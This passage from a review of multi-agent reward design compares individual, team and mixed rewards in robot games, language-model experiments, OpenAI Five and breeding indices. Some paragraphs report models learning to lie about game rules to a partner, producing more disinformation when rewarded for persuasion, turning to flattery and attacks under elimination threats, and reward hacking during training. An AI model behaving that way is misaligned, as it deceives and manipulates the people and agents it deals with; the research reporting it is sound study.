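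These results confirm the collapse that Perolat and colleagues found, but not the recovery. On one map, agents can defend closed rooms with a beam, yet individual reward reached only 71, against 338 for team reward. The maps and learning methods differ, so this is not a failed replication, but it gives designers reason not to count on conflict to protect a shared resource. Guo and colleagues also chose games that contain social dilemmas, so their results show how much individual reward can reduce performance in a dilemma, but not how common such dilemmas are.

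### Language models with separate rewards

Language models start with human norms of fairness learned from text, but training on individual reward can still make them selfish. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three repeated two-player games, with each player learning from its own reward. One game was a prisoner's dilemma with the name and the usual action labels removed. All the models started that game with scores above the level of mutual selfishness and drifted down to it. Training also ended in mutual selfishness in the other two games.

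The outcome is clearest in Trust-and-Split, where two players divide ten coins in each round. The players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which of them values the coins at 10 points each and which at 1. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The pair earns the most when both tell the truth and the player who values the coins more takes all ten, which yields 100 points, or an average of 50 per player. The roles even out over many rounds. Models trained on their own rewards told the truth about their hands, but each demanded all ten coins. Each got five, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Models trained on the sum of both rewards averaged 49.9.

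However, when the cooperative models were paired with the selfish ones, they earned 17.5 per round while their opponents earned 50.6. Individual reward at least teaches an agent not to give everything away, which matters if it will meet agents from outside its team. But it can also teach deception. When Piche and colleagues trained a model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, the learner sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and the larger model accepted the lie.

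In repeated games, a self-interested player can do better by cooperating with cooperators and retaliating against cheats. Agents did not learn this strategy under ordinary training. With a method called Advantage Alignment, they learned it in most runs, and their average score against each other in Trust-and-Split rose to 41.6, although two of eight runs still ended in selfish play. The method adds a term to each agent's update that depends on how well the other agent is doing, so the agents no longer learned from their own results alone.

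In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a form of reward by rank. Two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 people compared pairs of messages, and El and Zou used two methods to train each model on the winners. The trained models won more often than the originals but also misled more. Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. Across the two models and five measures of harmful content, nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under one method and 6.6% under the other.

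In El and Zou's setup, a message could not damage its rival, so the harm fell on the audience, whose interests the reward did not include. They did not train a comparison model to persuade an audience when no rival was present, so their results do not show how much of the harm comes from competition and how much from rewarding persuasion.

Other experiments describe the incentives in the prompt without training the models on them. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models that a debate would have only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On open-ended research questions, a score for boasting, flattery, inflammatory language and personal attacks rose from 0.25 to 1.15, and a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.10. Adding a judge that commented on the quality of the answers lowered the behaviour score to 0.55.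 These results show that models can recognise and act out a contest, but the dramatic wording may have prompted some of the behaviour.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, examined ignored side effects more precisely. An agent could give up a small reward and pay a fee to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's task. This always helped the team, but the agent received only a share of the team's benefit. With these payoffs, helping increased the agent's own reward only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee, or 0.45 for a fee of 0.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this threshold and always did when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping reduced its own reward, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

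Fable 5's generosity depended on the setting. In the full version of the game, where its partner was not following a script, Fable 5 paid to uncover the danger only 5.6% of the time once the fee reached 0.15. A model's existing inclinations can thus outweigh a selfish incentive stated in a prompt, but not reliably. When Piche and colleagues trained models on that incentive, the training overrode those inclinations in every model family.

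### When individual reward is good enough

The case for individual reward is strongest when agents hardly affect one another. In the four-robot game, suppose blocking takes e from each of the other robots instead of 1, and clearing gives each of them e. Blocking then adds 3 − 3e to team output and hauling adds 2. If e is below one third, blocking is the best action for the team as well as for the robot. Individual reward is then aligned, meaning that a robot can raise its reward by its own actions only when team output rises too. Side effects can be above zero as long as they are too small to change which action is best.

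Where this holds, learning from individual results can require much less experience. Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved this in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* with a deliberately easy problem. Each of n agents chooses between two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0, without knowing in advance which is which. If the learning program sees only the team's average, each trial gives it one of n + 1 possible numbers. After m trials there are at most (n + 1)ᵐ possible sequences of results, so the program can arrive at no more than that many different policies. Each policy is close to perfect for only a fraction of the 2ⁿ possible arrangements of right actions, and this fraction shrinks exponentially as the team grows. To be reliable in every case, the program therefore needs at least about 0.32n/log(n + 1) trials, which is roughly proportional to the size of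 the team.

For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, the formula gives a minimum of about 2,800 days. Bagnell and Ng estimate that it would take on the order of 100,000. If each agent sees its own result, one trial is enough in this problem, because an agent that scores 0 knows that the other action is right. Bagnell and Ng also proved more generally that when agents' individual rewards are uncertain and each agent affects a limited number of neighbours, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents, provided that the agents explore enough.

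The program in the general result uses individual results as information. It builds a model of the whole system from them, then chooses the policy with the best team average. Agents never have to pursue their own results, so this is not quite a proof in favour of individual reward. In a separate experiment, Bagnell and Ng had agents look after a ring of computers, each more likely to crash if a neighbour had crashed. The agents learned directly from the rewards in their own neighbourhood. They needed about the same amount of experience at every team size tested, up to more than 100, while learning from team reward slowed roughly in proportion to team size. But agents trained on local rewards are not guaranteed to find the best policy for the team.

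Individual reward therefore saves the most experience in large teams, but it can also do the most harm there. If a blocking robot affects everyone in a team of n, blocking is best for the team only while e is below 1/(n − 1). With 101 robots, individual reward becomes misleading once blocking takes more than 0.01 from each of the others. The number of agents matters less than how many others each one can help or harm, and Bagnell and Ng avoid the problem by limiting the number of neighbours that each agent affects.

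Recent experiments in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) fit this pattern. Le and Ta used the same algorithm to train agents on team reward and on individual reward in two foraging games. Agents trained on team reward learned to cooperate in both. Agents trained on individual reward learned faster in one game but settled on a poor policy in the other, where they had to work together. Le and Ta propose a method that tracks which agents can affect which others. When it updates an agent, it counts another agent's reward only from the first moment the updated agent's action could have influenced that reward. This comes close to individual reward when agents rarely interact and becomes team reward when they interact constantly.

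In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026), simulated drones flew to inspection sites, worked there for several time steps and had to return before their batteries ran out. Drones with individual rewards completed at least 80% of missions. As the map and the team grew, these drones succeeded more often and in fewer steps than drones that shared one reward. The task suits individual reward because drones can work at different sites, or on separate parts of the same site, without getting in each other's way. The reward was not entirely individual, since every drone also received a collective reward when the team had finished all the tasks.

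## Team reward, free-riding and lazy agents

Under team reward, every agent's reward is G itself, so the rewards are aligned without the designer needing to know how the agents affect one another. In the four-robot game, clearing becomes each robot's best action. Tipping over the others' pallets raised a robot's reward under reward by rank, but now lowers it by 3.5, the same amount the team loses.

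Even with an aligned reward, a team can get stuck on a joint policy that isn't the best one. Suppose clearing helps the other robots only if at least two robots clear in the same round. If all four robots haul, they produce 8. If one switches to clearing alone, output falls to 6, so no robot gains by switching, although all four would produce 12 by clearing together. Under team reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because no robot can improve on the highest possible output, but worse equilibria can also exist.

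Agents also sometimes do almost nothing under team reward, and researchers give this behaviour overlapping names. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists "free-riding / lazy agent" as a single failure, in which one agent contributes a negligible amount but receives equal credit. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines laziness as badly behaved agents receiving positive rewards for the good behaviour of others. Both definitions describe how the reward is shared, but not why an agent would stop working. It might stop because working lowers its own net reward, or because it never learns during training that its work helps. Giving the agent a larger share of the output solves the first problem but doesn't help with the second.

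### Free-riding needs a private cost

Suppose hauling, clearing and blocking each drain a robot's battery, and the designer subtracts 1 from the robot's reward for the energy used. A robot can also stay idle, which avoids this penalty but adds nothing to G. The designer divides G equally among the four robots. Clearing adds 3 to G, but the robot receives a quarter of this, so its reward changes by 3/4 − 1 = −1/4. Hauling changes it by 2/4 − 1 = −1/2. Every robot does best by idling, and all of them end with 0. If all four cleared, each would receive 12/4 − 1 = 2, but a robot that idled while the other three cleared would receive 9/4 = 2.25. This is free-riding, which means withholding effort that carries a penalty while sharing in what others produce.

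If each robot receives the whole of G instead, clearing raises its reward by 3 − 1 = 2, so it clears. It would break even with a one-third share of G. A training program can give every robot the whole of G because the reward is only a number, but a company cannot pay its entire revenue to every worker. That limit is central to Bengt Holmström's 1982 theory of moral hazard in teams.

When work has no private cost, even a quarter share of the team reward is enough to motivate a robot to work, since it loses 3/4 by idling instead of clearing. A robot therefore never gains by shirking under a purely common reward. Explaining idleness as free-riding requires a private cost, such as a penalty for using fuel or another reward the agent gives up by working.

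Malenfant's game has such a cost, because an agent that uncovers a danger for its partner pays a fee and gives up a small reward of its own. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model, followed the free-riding calculation almost perfectly. It uncovered the danger in none of 405 decisions when its share of the team's benefit was just below the break-even point, and in 404 of 405 when its share was just above it.

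In other experiments, language models contribute when they would do better to free-ride. In the game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players pay into a shared pool over several rounds, and if the pool misses its target, they all lose their savings with some probability. Even when scripted partners made every contribution a loss, no model took the best response of contributing nothing. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions they made when there was no risk of loss, so they had contributed partly because of how they understood the goal.

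Agents trained on a common reward do not reliably contribute when contributing lowers their own payoff. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams on a single shared reward, which made teammates' interests identical. During training, they tested it in a public goods game, where interests diverge because players keep whatever they do not contribute. The average contribution was 81% of a player's endowment at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at step 200, the end of training. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

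### Noise from teammates

Even without private costs, a robot has to discover that clearing raises G. It sees only the total, which also depends on its teammates. A teammate that picks one of the three original actions at random adds 0, 2 or 3 to the total with equal probability. The average is 5/3 and the variance is:

(0² + 2² + 3²)/3 − (5/3)² = 14/9

If the teammates choose independently, their variances add, so in a team of n robots the teammates' choices contribute a variance of σ² = 14(n − 1)/9 to each robot's reward. With four robots, this gives the standard deviation of 2.2 mentioned earlier, more than twice the difference of 1 between clearing and hauling.

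To see the effect of team size alone, suppose a larger team is split into separate aisles of four robots, so that every action still adds 0, 2 or 3 to the total. With 100 robots, the standard deviation rises to 12.4, but the difference between clearing and hauling is still 1.

Now suppose a robot tries clearing and hauling m times each and compares the average rewards. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/m). For clearing to come out ahead about 98% of the time, the true difference of 1 must be at least two of these standard deviations:

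1 ≥ 2σ√(2/m), so m ≥ 8σ² ≈ 12.4(n − 1)

The robot needs 38 trials of each action in a team of 4 and 1,232 in a team of 100, so the number grows in proportion to the number of teammates. Rewarding the robots with the team's average instead of its total does not help, because this shrinks the difference and the noise equally. Under individual reward, the only other robots that affect a robot's reward are the three in its aisle, so the same calculation gives 16 trials for any number of aisles, but the robot learns to block.

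Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a more general version for policy-gradient methods. Updates based on the value of the team's joint action have more variance than updates based on the value of one agent's action, averaged over what its teammates might do. The extra variance grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of their advantages. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the agent's actions. In the four-robot game, each teammate adds a variance of 14/9, which is the average squared advantage.

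The noise comes from teammates' changing choices, so it falls as those choices become stable. If a robot's teammates all kept to fixed actions, it would need to try each of its own actions only once. But the robots usually explore at the same time, and one may settle on a poor action because its early trials coincided with rounds in which its teammates did well. Rewarding a robot for its teammates' good work makes it harder to tell how good its own actions are, but gives it no reason to prefer bad ones.

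### Hunters that share their prey

Free-riding and noise can occur together, and a larger group can make both worse. *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), by Zhao and colleagues, used multi-agent reinforcement learning to test the idea that animals hunt together because they share the prey. Simulated predators that learned from their own rewards coordinated reliably and outperformed those that shared rewards. Sharing led to free-riding and was not a Nash equilibrium, and the benefit of adding predators levelled off at a small group size.

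Individual reward had the largest advantage when hunting was difficult, the group was large and actions carried a high penalty. Free-riding would explain the effect of the penalty, because a predator takes the full penalty for a chase but receives only part of the reward for the prey. The effect of group size fits either explanation, since a larger group both reduces each predator's share and adds noise from teammates.

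Agents that share rewards can still learn to coordinate. Nagoya University's *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024) describes simulated predators that learned to hunt together in expectation of dividing the prey, with one chasing and another waiting in ambush. Team reward also performed best in all nine of Guo and colleagues' games, but those were social dilemmas, whereas a predator pursuing its own catch can help the others by driving the prey towards them.

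### Lazy agents and value decomposition

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem that can arise even when acting carries no individual penalty. After one agent learns a useful policy, a second agent's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so the second agent learns to do little. For example, suppose a two-player football team is rewarded for the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots usually waste chances, and it learns to stop shooting.

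Avoiding shots is the right choice for the weaker player at its current skill, but it also stops the player from improving. The same could happen to a robot if its first 50 attempts at clearing each lowered G by 1 and every later attempt raised it by 3. After a few attempts, idling would look better than clearing, and the robot would stop practising. Giving it a larger share of G would only make its early losses larger.

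Sunehag and colleagues observed this problem when they trained a single program to control both agents. Agents that learn separately face the noise described above. An agent may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight and credit its own last action. Sunehag's team cites Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, who found in 1998 that separate learners could fail at an apparently trivial game with two agents and three actions each, partly because the learners could not tell a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment.

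Their remedy, value decomposition, splits an estimate of the team's future reward into one part for each agent:

Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done, and aᵢ is the action it takes. Each agent has a neural network that estimates its own term. During training, the program adds the terms, compares the sum with the team's result and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. The agents never receive individual rewards. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network. Together these choices also give the highest sum, so the agents can act separately.

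The mixed round of the four-robot game shows how this reduces the noise. Two robots haul, one clears and one blocks, and G is 7. If the clearer had learned separately, it would expect 8 from clearing, its own 3 plus an average of 5 from three random teammates. It would lower its estimate for clearing, although that was the right action. With value decomposition, the learned values for the four actions are 2, 2, 3 and 0, which add up to 7, so there is no error and no estimate changes.

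Because G has no other source of randomness, 2n + 1 suitably varied rounds are enough to rank every robot's actions, which is 9 rounds for 4 robots and 201 for 100. A robot learning separately in the team of 100 would need about 3,700 rounds to try each of its three actions 1,232 times. A neural network would need more rounds than this minimum, but the comparison shows how much information separate learners fail to use.

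Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition on pairs of agents in small mazes. Each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. In Fetch, the team scored 3 points when an agent picked up an item and 5 when it delivered the item to the starting area. The other games required agents to pass each other in narrow corridors or to divide up food that was worth ten times as much when one particular agent ate it. Across seven tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each, value decomposition did much better than either separate learners or a single program that controlled both agents. In Fetch, an agent's own value estimate rose just before it delivered an item, even though the agents received no information about which of them had earned a reward.

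Value decomposition alone did not eliminate the lazy-agent problem. In the version of Fetch with a single corridor, one agent still became lazy until Sunehag and colleagues made both agents share a network. With shared weights, whatever one agent learns also changes the other's behaviour, so a weaker partner cannot fall behind. Adding a label identifying which agent the network was controlling let the pair learn the task perfectly. But shared weights caused difficulties in the food game, where the two agents' rewards differed tenfold.

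Shared weights also offset the noise from a growing team. If n robots use one policy, each round provides n trials of it instead of one. In the four-robot game and its larger versions, the signal and the noise in the combined update then grow at the same rate, so the number of rounds needed no longer rises with team size. This works because every robot should learn the same thing. If the robots needed different skills, each would learn less from the others' trials.

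The sum is also an assumption, and it fails when clearing needs two robots. The first clearer lowers G by 2 and the second raises it by 4, so no fixed value for clearing fits both cases. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) instead estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal relation to the team reward, and penalised agents for which they found none. This improved the team's performance and the agents' individual abilities.

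### A lazy partner in a team of two language models

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in a team of only two. They studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a mathematics problem. The planner is supposed to break the problem into steps and check progress, while the reasoner does the calculations. Both use the same model with different instructions, and training gives every turn the same credit, based on the final answer.

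In one example, the system had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation itself and got 2,520 instead of 1,260 because it accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E. The reasoner returned a blank reply and then repeated the wrong answer.

To measure idleness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's contribution and recorded how much its predictions for the next contribution changed. A small change means the blocked contribution had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During ReMA training, the planner's influence grew while the reasoner's fell almost to zero. Training should have raised accuracy, but on a set of 500 problems it fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% and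 narrowed the gap in influence without closing it.

Neither agent had an individual penalty to avoid, and with only two agents there was little noise from teammates. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the update rule, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. If two conversations reach the correct answer, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short conversation's turns three times as strongly. Conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter during the first 20 training steps, so the rule could also reinforce laziness.

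However, when the answers are wrong, the same division makes the penalty on each turn three times as strong in the short conversation. Zhang and colleagues state that training penalises short failures less, but their formula implies the opposite, so the theory does not establish that training favours short conversations overall. The experiments offer better support. When the researchers restored the division in their improved system, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks they checked, for example from 52.3% to 47.9% on a set of olympiad problems.

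Their improved system drops the division and adds a score for each contribution's influence on the next one. It also lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again, and rewards it for doing so when this makes a correct final answer more likely. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size (parameters) | Single agent | ReMA | Improved system |
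|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

With ReMA, two agents did worse than one at every model size, and the changes reversed this. Reducing laziness accounts for only part of the gain. Removing the restart option also lowered accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues had first taught the model to restart, using examples they prepared with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Training was also more stable with the improved system, whereas ReMA's average reward fell to zero after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and after about 20 with the smallest. When another model scored each turn separately, training still collapsed after about 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well.

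### Teams that learn from team reward alone

Later experiments suggest that plain team reward often works better than early results implied. AIhub's *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022) reports that policy-gradient methods beat a leading value-decomposition method in five scenarios of a football simulation. They also matched or exceeded value-decomposition networks in the card game Hanabi with two to five players. Zarov and colleagues cite similar results from the video game StarCraft, where agents that shared weights and learned from team reward alone matched methods designed for credit assignment.

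Their own experiment extends this to larger teams of language models. A lead agent hires up to eight specialists, which communicate through a message board and share files. All the agents use the same 120-billion-parameter model, and every word they produce receives the same credit. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. If the specialists were becoming lazy, one would expect that share to fall.

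Zarov and colleagues tried to prevent inactivity by penalising teams that hired fewer specialists than allowed and, in some environments, excluding attempts that earned no reward. They dealt with noise by using large batches, at first 200 groups of 16 attempts and later up to 900 groups. They did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, so the rise in scores does not show that training a team was better than training one agent. At test time, letting one agent think for longer recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage, but took about three times as long.

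The experiment shows that a team of nine can learn useful behaviour without estimates of individual contributions. The researchers are unsure whether the method alone would work for teams of hundreds, because uniform credit gives some agents too much and others too little, which adds variance to the updates.

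## Mixing individual and team reward

A designer does not have to choose between individual and team reward, because an agent's reward can be a weighted mixture of the two:

reward = (1 − τ) × own result + τ × team average

The mixing weight, τ, is the share of the reward that comes from the team average. Setting τ to 0 gives individual reward, and setting it to 1 gives team reward, since the average ranks actions in the same order as G. Values in between place the unit of selection between the individual and the group.

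| Action | Adds to own earnings | Adds to team average | Value under mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul | 2 | 1/2 | 2 − 1.5τ |
| Clear | 0 | 3/4 | 0.75τ |
| Block | 3 | 0 | 3 − 3τ |

In the four-robot game, hauling overtakes blocking when 2 − 1.5τ exceeds 3 − 3τ, which means τ > 2/3. Clearing overtakes hauling when 0.75τ exceeds 2 − 1.5τ, which means τ > 8/9. Below 2/3, all four robots therefore learn to block and produce nothing. Between 2/3 and 8/9 they all haul and produce 8, and above 8/9 they all clear and produce 12.

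Team output rises in steps, so a moderate amount of sharing can have no effect. A designer who tried an even split in this game would see the robots block exactly as before and might wrongly conclude that sharing rewards doesn't help.

### The breeders' index

Animal breeders use the same mixture in a different form. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes an index that scores each animal by its own performance plus g times the summed performance of its group mates. Setting g to 0 gives individual selection, and setting it to 1 gives group selection.

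To convert τ into g, write the team average as the agent's own result plus everyone else's, divided by the number of agents, N. The mixed reward then becomes:

(1 − τ + τ/N) × own result + (τ/N) × sum of the others' results

Dividing by the weight on the agent's own result leaves the ranking of actions unchanged and gives the breeders' index, with:

g = τ / (N − (N − 1)τ)

For four robots, an even split between individual and team reward gives a g of only 0.2, so each teammate's result counts a fifth as much as the robot's own. The thresholds of 2/3 and 8/9 become g = 1/3 and g = 2/3, which are easier to see because hauling is worth 2, clearing 3g and blocking 3 − 3g. Reward by rank, which subtracts the average of the other three robots' earnings from the robot's own, sets g to −1/3.

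A robot that clears instead of hauling gives up 2 and raises its teammates' combined earnings by 3, so clearing beats hauling when 3g > 2. This is Hamilton's rule, rb > c, with g in place of relatedness, r. Unlike relatedness, g does not depend on how similar the agents are, so a designer can get completely different agents to help one another by setting g high enough.

Breeders can combine group selection with kinship. The accuracy of selection is how well the index tracks an animal's total genetic effect on itself and its group mates. The numerator of their formula for accuracy multiplies the total heritable variation by g + r + (n − 2)gr, where r is relatedness and n is group size, so g and r have identical roles. In a group of 16 half-siblings with g at 0.23, roughly the conditions in the family cages of the quail experiment, g and r together add 0.48 and the product term adds 0.81. Most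 of this factor therefore comes from combining kinship with group selection.

A second term in the formula can be negative if animals with good genes for their own performance harm their group mates. This term shrinks as either g or r rises, and disappears when either reaches 1. The same review calculates the consequences for survival in laying hens, using genetic estimates from two populations.

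| Predicted change in survival per generation (days) | Unrelated cagemates | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbred hens, individual selection | −8.1 | +8.1 |
| Crossbred hens, group selection | +10.5 | +24.1 |
| Purebred hens, individual selection | +9.7 | +15.5 |
| Purebred hens, group selection | +9.6 | +22.1 |

In the crossbred hens, genes that helped a bird survive tended to harm its cagemates, so individual selection among unrelated birds would shorten lives. The purebred hens had no such conflict, and individual selection would do as well as group selection when cagemates were unrelated. The weight the group needs depends on how much an individual's success comes at the others' expense.

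### Starting low and finishing high

Mixing can also reduce the noise of team reward, but whether this speeds up learning depends on what the agent still has to learn. Suppose a robot has to learn that hauling is better than standing idle. Hauling has no effect on the other robots, so on the breeders' scale it is worth 2 at every value of g. Lowering g therefore reduces the noise without weakening the signal. In the warehouse with 100 robots in separate aisles of four, by the same standard of reliability as before, the robot needs about 4 trials of each action under individual reward and 308 under team reward.

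Learning to clear is different, because clearing's advantage over hauling is 3g − 2, which is negative below g = 2/3 and very small just above it. With four robots and g = 0.8, a robot needs about 200 trials of each action to tell that clearing is better, compared with 38 under full team reward. A low team weight therefore helps agents learn skills that benefit both themselves and the team, while a high weight helps them learn to make sacrifices. If agents need to learn both, the designer can start with a low weight and raise it during training.

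OpenAI mixed individual and team reward to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a copy of the same neural network controlled each of OpenAI's heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula and calls the mixing weight "team spirit". A hero's own reward included the gold and experience it gained, with a penalty for dying. Every hero on the team received the reward for some events, such as destroying a tower or winning the game, so the heroes had some common interest even when team spirit was zero.

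Team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0 over the original training run. Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to eventually act for the whole team's success, but they found that a lower setting made early updates less noisy and gave each hero a clearer reward for learning to fight. In a smaller test of early training, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The researchers expected 1.0 to be best later, but the test did not run that long.

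OpenAI later trained a second system from scratch, using about a fifth of the computing power and the final version of the game and code. OpenAI raised its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8, starting about 13 days into training. The plan was to reach 1.0, but OpenAI stopped because the new system was already winning over 98% of its games against the original. With five heroes, 0.8 corresponds to a g of 0.44, so a teammate's gains counted less than half as much as the hero's own. Full team reward was evidently unnecessary for this level of play. The two runs differed in too many other ways to show which final setting was better.

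Berner and colleagues also made rewards zero-sum between the teams by subtracting the enemies' average reward from each hero's. Subtracting teammates' rewards encourages sabotage within a team, but opposing teams in Dota 2 are supposed to harm each other. The same policy controlled both teams in most training games, so without the subtraction it could have increased everyone's reward by having the teams collect gold and leave each other alone.

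### Partly selfish teams

OpenAI treated a low team spirit as a temporary aid to learning, but other experiments suggest that some self-interest can be useful throughout training. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) divided a population into small teams and gave every agent three weights, together called its credo. One weight applies to the agent's own reward, one to its team's average and one to the average of the whole population. The weights add up to 1, and all agents in a run had the same credo. Radke and colleagues tested all 21 combinations in steps of 0.2.

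They first used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams of five. In each round an agent met a random partner, saw only which team the partner belonged to, and chose whether to cooperate, which lowered its own payoff and raised the partner's by 5. When cooperating lowered the agent's payoff by 1 and partners were equally likely to come from any team, agents rewarded only for their own payoff quickly stopped cooperating, and agents rewarded only for the population's payoff learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents rewarded only for their team's payoff learned to cooperate with teammates, and almost all of them cooperated with outsiders too.

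The reward does not explain this generosity to outsiders, because helping an outsider takes 1 unit of reward from the agent's team and benefits only another team. An agent could have raised its own reward by refusing. Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing rewards made them less variable and that successful cooperation with teammates strongly pushed the agents towards cooperating in general. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), found the same generosity when the recipient gained 5 or 10 times what the helper gave up, but not when it gained only twice as much. A designer should not rely on this generosity, because a better learner might discover that refusing outsiders raises its reward.

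In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the river. Six agents in three teams of two learned by proximal policy optimization, with eight runs for each combination of weights. Completely selfish agents earned the least. Agents that put 20% of the weight on their own reward and 80% on the population's earned 33% more than agents that shared everything, and agents that put all or most of the weight on their two-member team's reward earned at least 30% more.

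Radke and colleagues attribute the difference to the division of labour. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples, because the cleaners received enough reward from the pickers' apples that they never learned to pick. With 20% self-interest, two agents cleaned and four picked. The reward arithmetic fits this explanation. An apple raises its picker's reward by 1/6 under full sharing and by 0.2 + 0.8/6, or 1/3, with 20% self-interest, so the benefit of picking is twice as large and easier to notice.

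Two-member teams reached a similar arrangement in another way. With 80% of the weight on team reward and 20% on individual reward, two of the three teams had one cleaner and one picker, and both members of the third team picked. With 60% on team reward, only one team divided the work properly, and the population's average reward was 250, compared with 299 at 80%.

Full sharing aligns the agents' rewards, but the agents failed to find a better joint policy that those rewards already favoured. A different learning method might therefore remove the advantage of partial selfishness. The account of who cleaned and who picked also comes from single runs. In the run with 20% self-interest, four pickers collected about 600 apples each, which would average 400 per agent, well above the reported population average of 306.

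### Larger teams

If sharing with everyone weakens the signal, the size of the sharing group should matter. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) describe one effect that favours larger teams and one that favours smaller ones. They illustrate the first with a task in which visiting one place gives no reward but makes one available at another. An agent on its own receives nothing during the visit. If it shares rewards with a teammate, the teammate may be collecting one at that moment, so the agent receives a reward during the visit and learns to repeat it. More teammates make this more likely.

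But an agent's own actions have less influence on the reward as the team grows. The proof by Radke and colleagues relies on the team's average reward varying less as more agents contribute to it. A designer could compensate for the smaller variation by multiplying the reward, but this would not remove the noise from teammates.

In a four-place version of the task, a single agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 67%. Larger teams visited the first place too often and the rewarding one too rarely. In Neural MMO, a survival game where agents had to collect both food and water, single agents earned nothing and teams of two to four did best. In Clean Up, the best teams had two or four members. In teams of six, two of the three cleaners often worked on the same stretch of river.

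Crowding may have caused some of the decline in Clean Up. The whole population formed one team, so a larger team also meant more agents on the same map, and the researchers measured the average reward per agent. The credo experiments avoid this problem by keeping the population at six and varying only how reward is shared. Together, the results make a reasonable case that agents learning separately can do better when they share reward with a few others than with everyone.

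The best weights are hard to know in advance, so *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) lets agents adjust their own. Each agent has a second learner that changes the agent's credo in steps of 0.2, at intervals of one or more games, and keeps the changes that increase its reward. In preliminary tests in Clean Up, agents that started with poor weights moved to better ones and earned more as a group.

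### How much sharing removes a dilemma

The four-robot game has exact thresholds because its payoffs are simple. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a comparable threshold for social dilemmas in general, called the self-interest level. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. The mixing rule corresponds to s = 1 − τ + τ/N.

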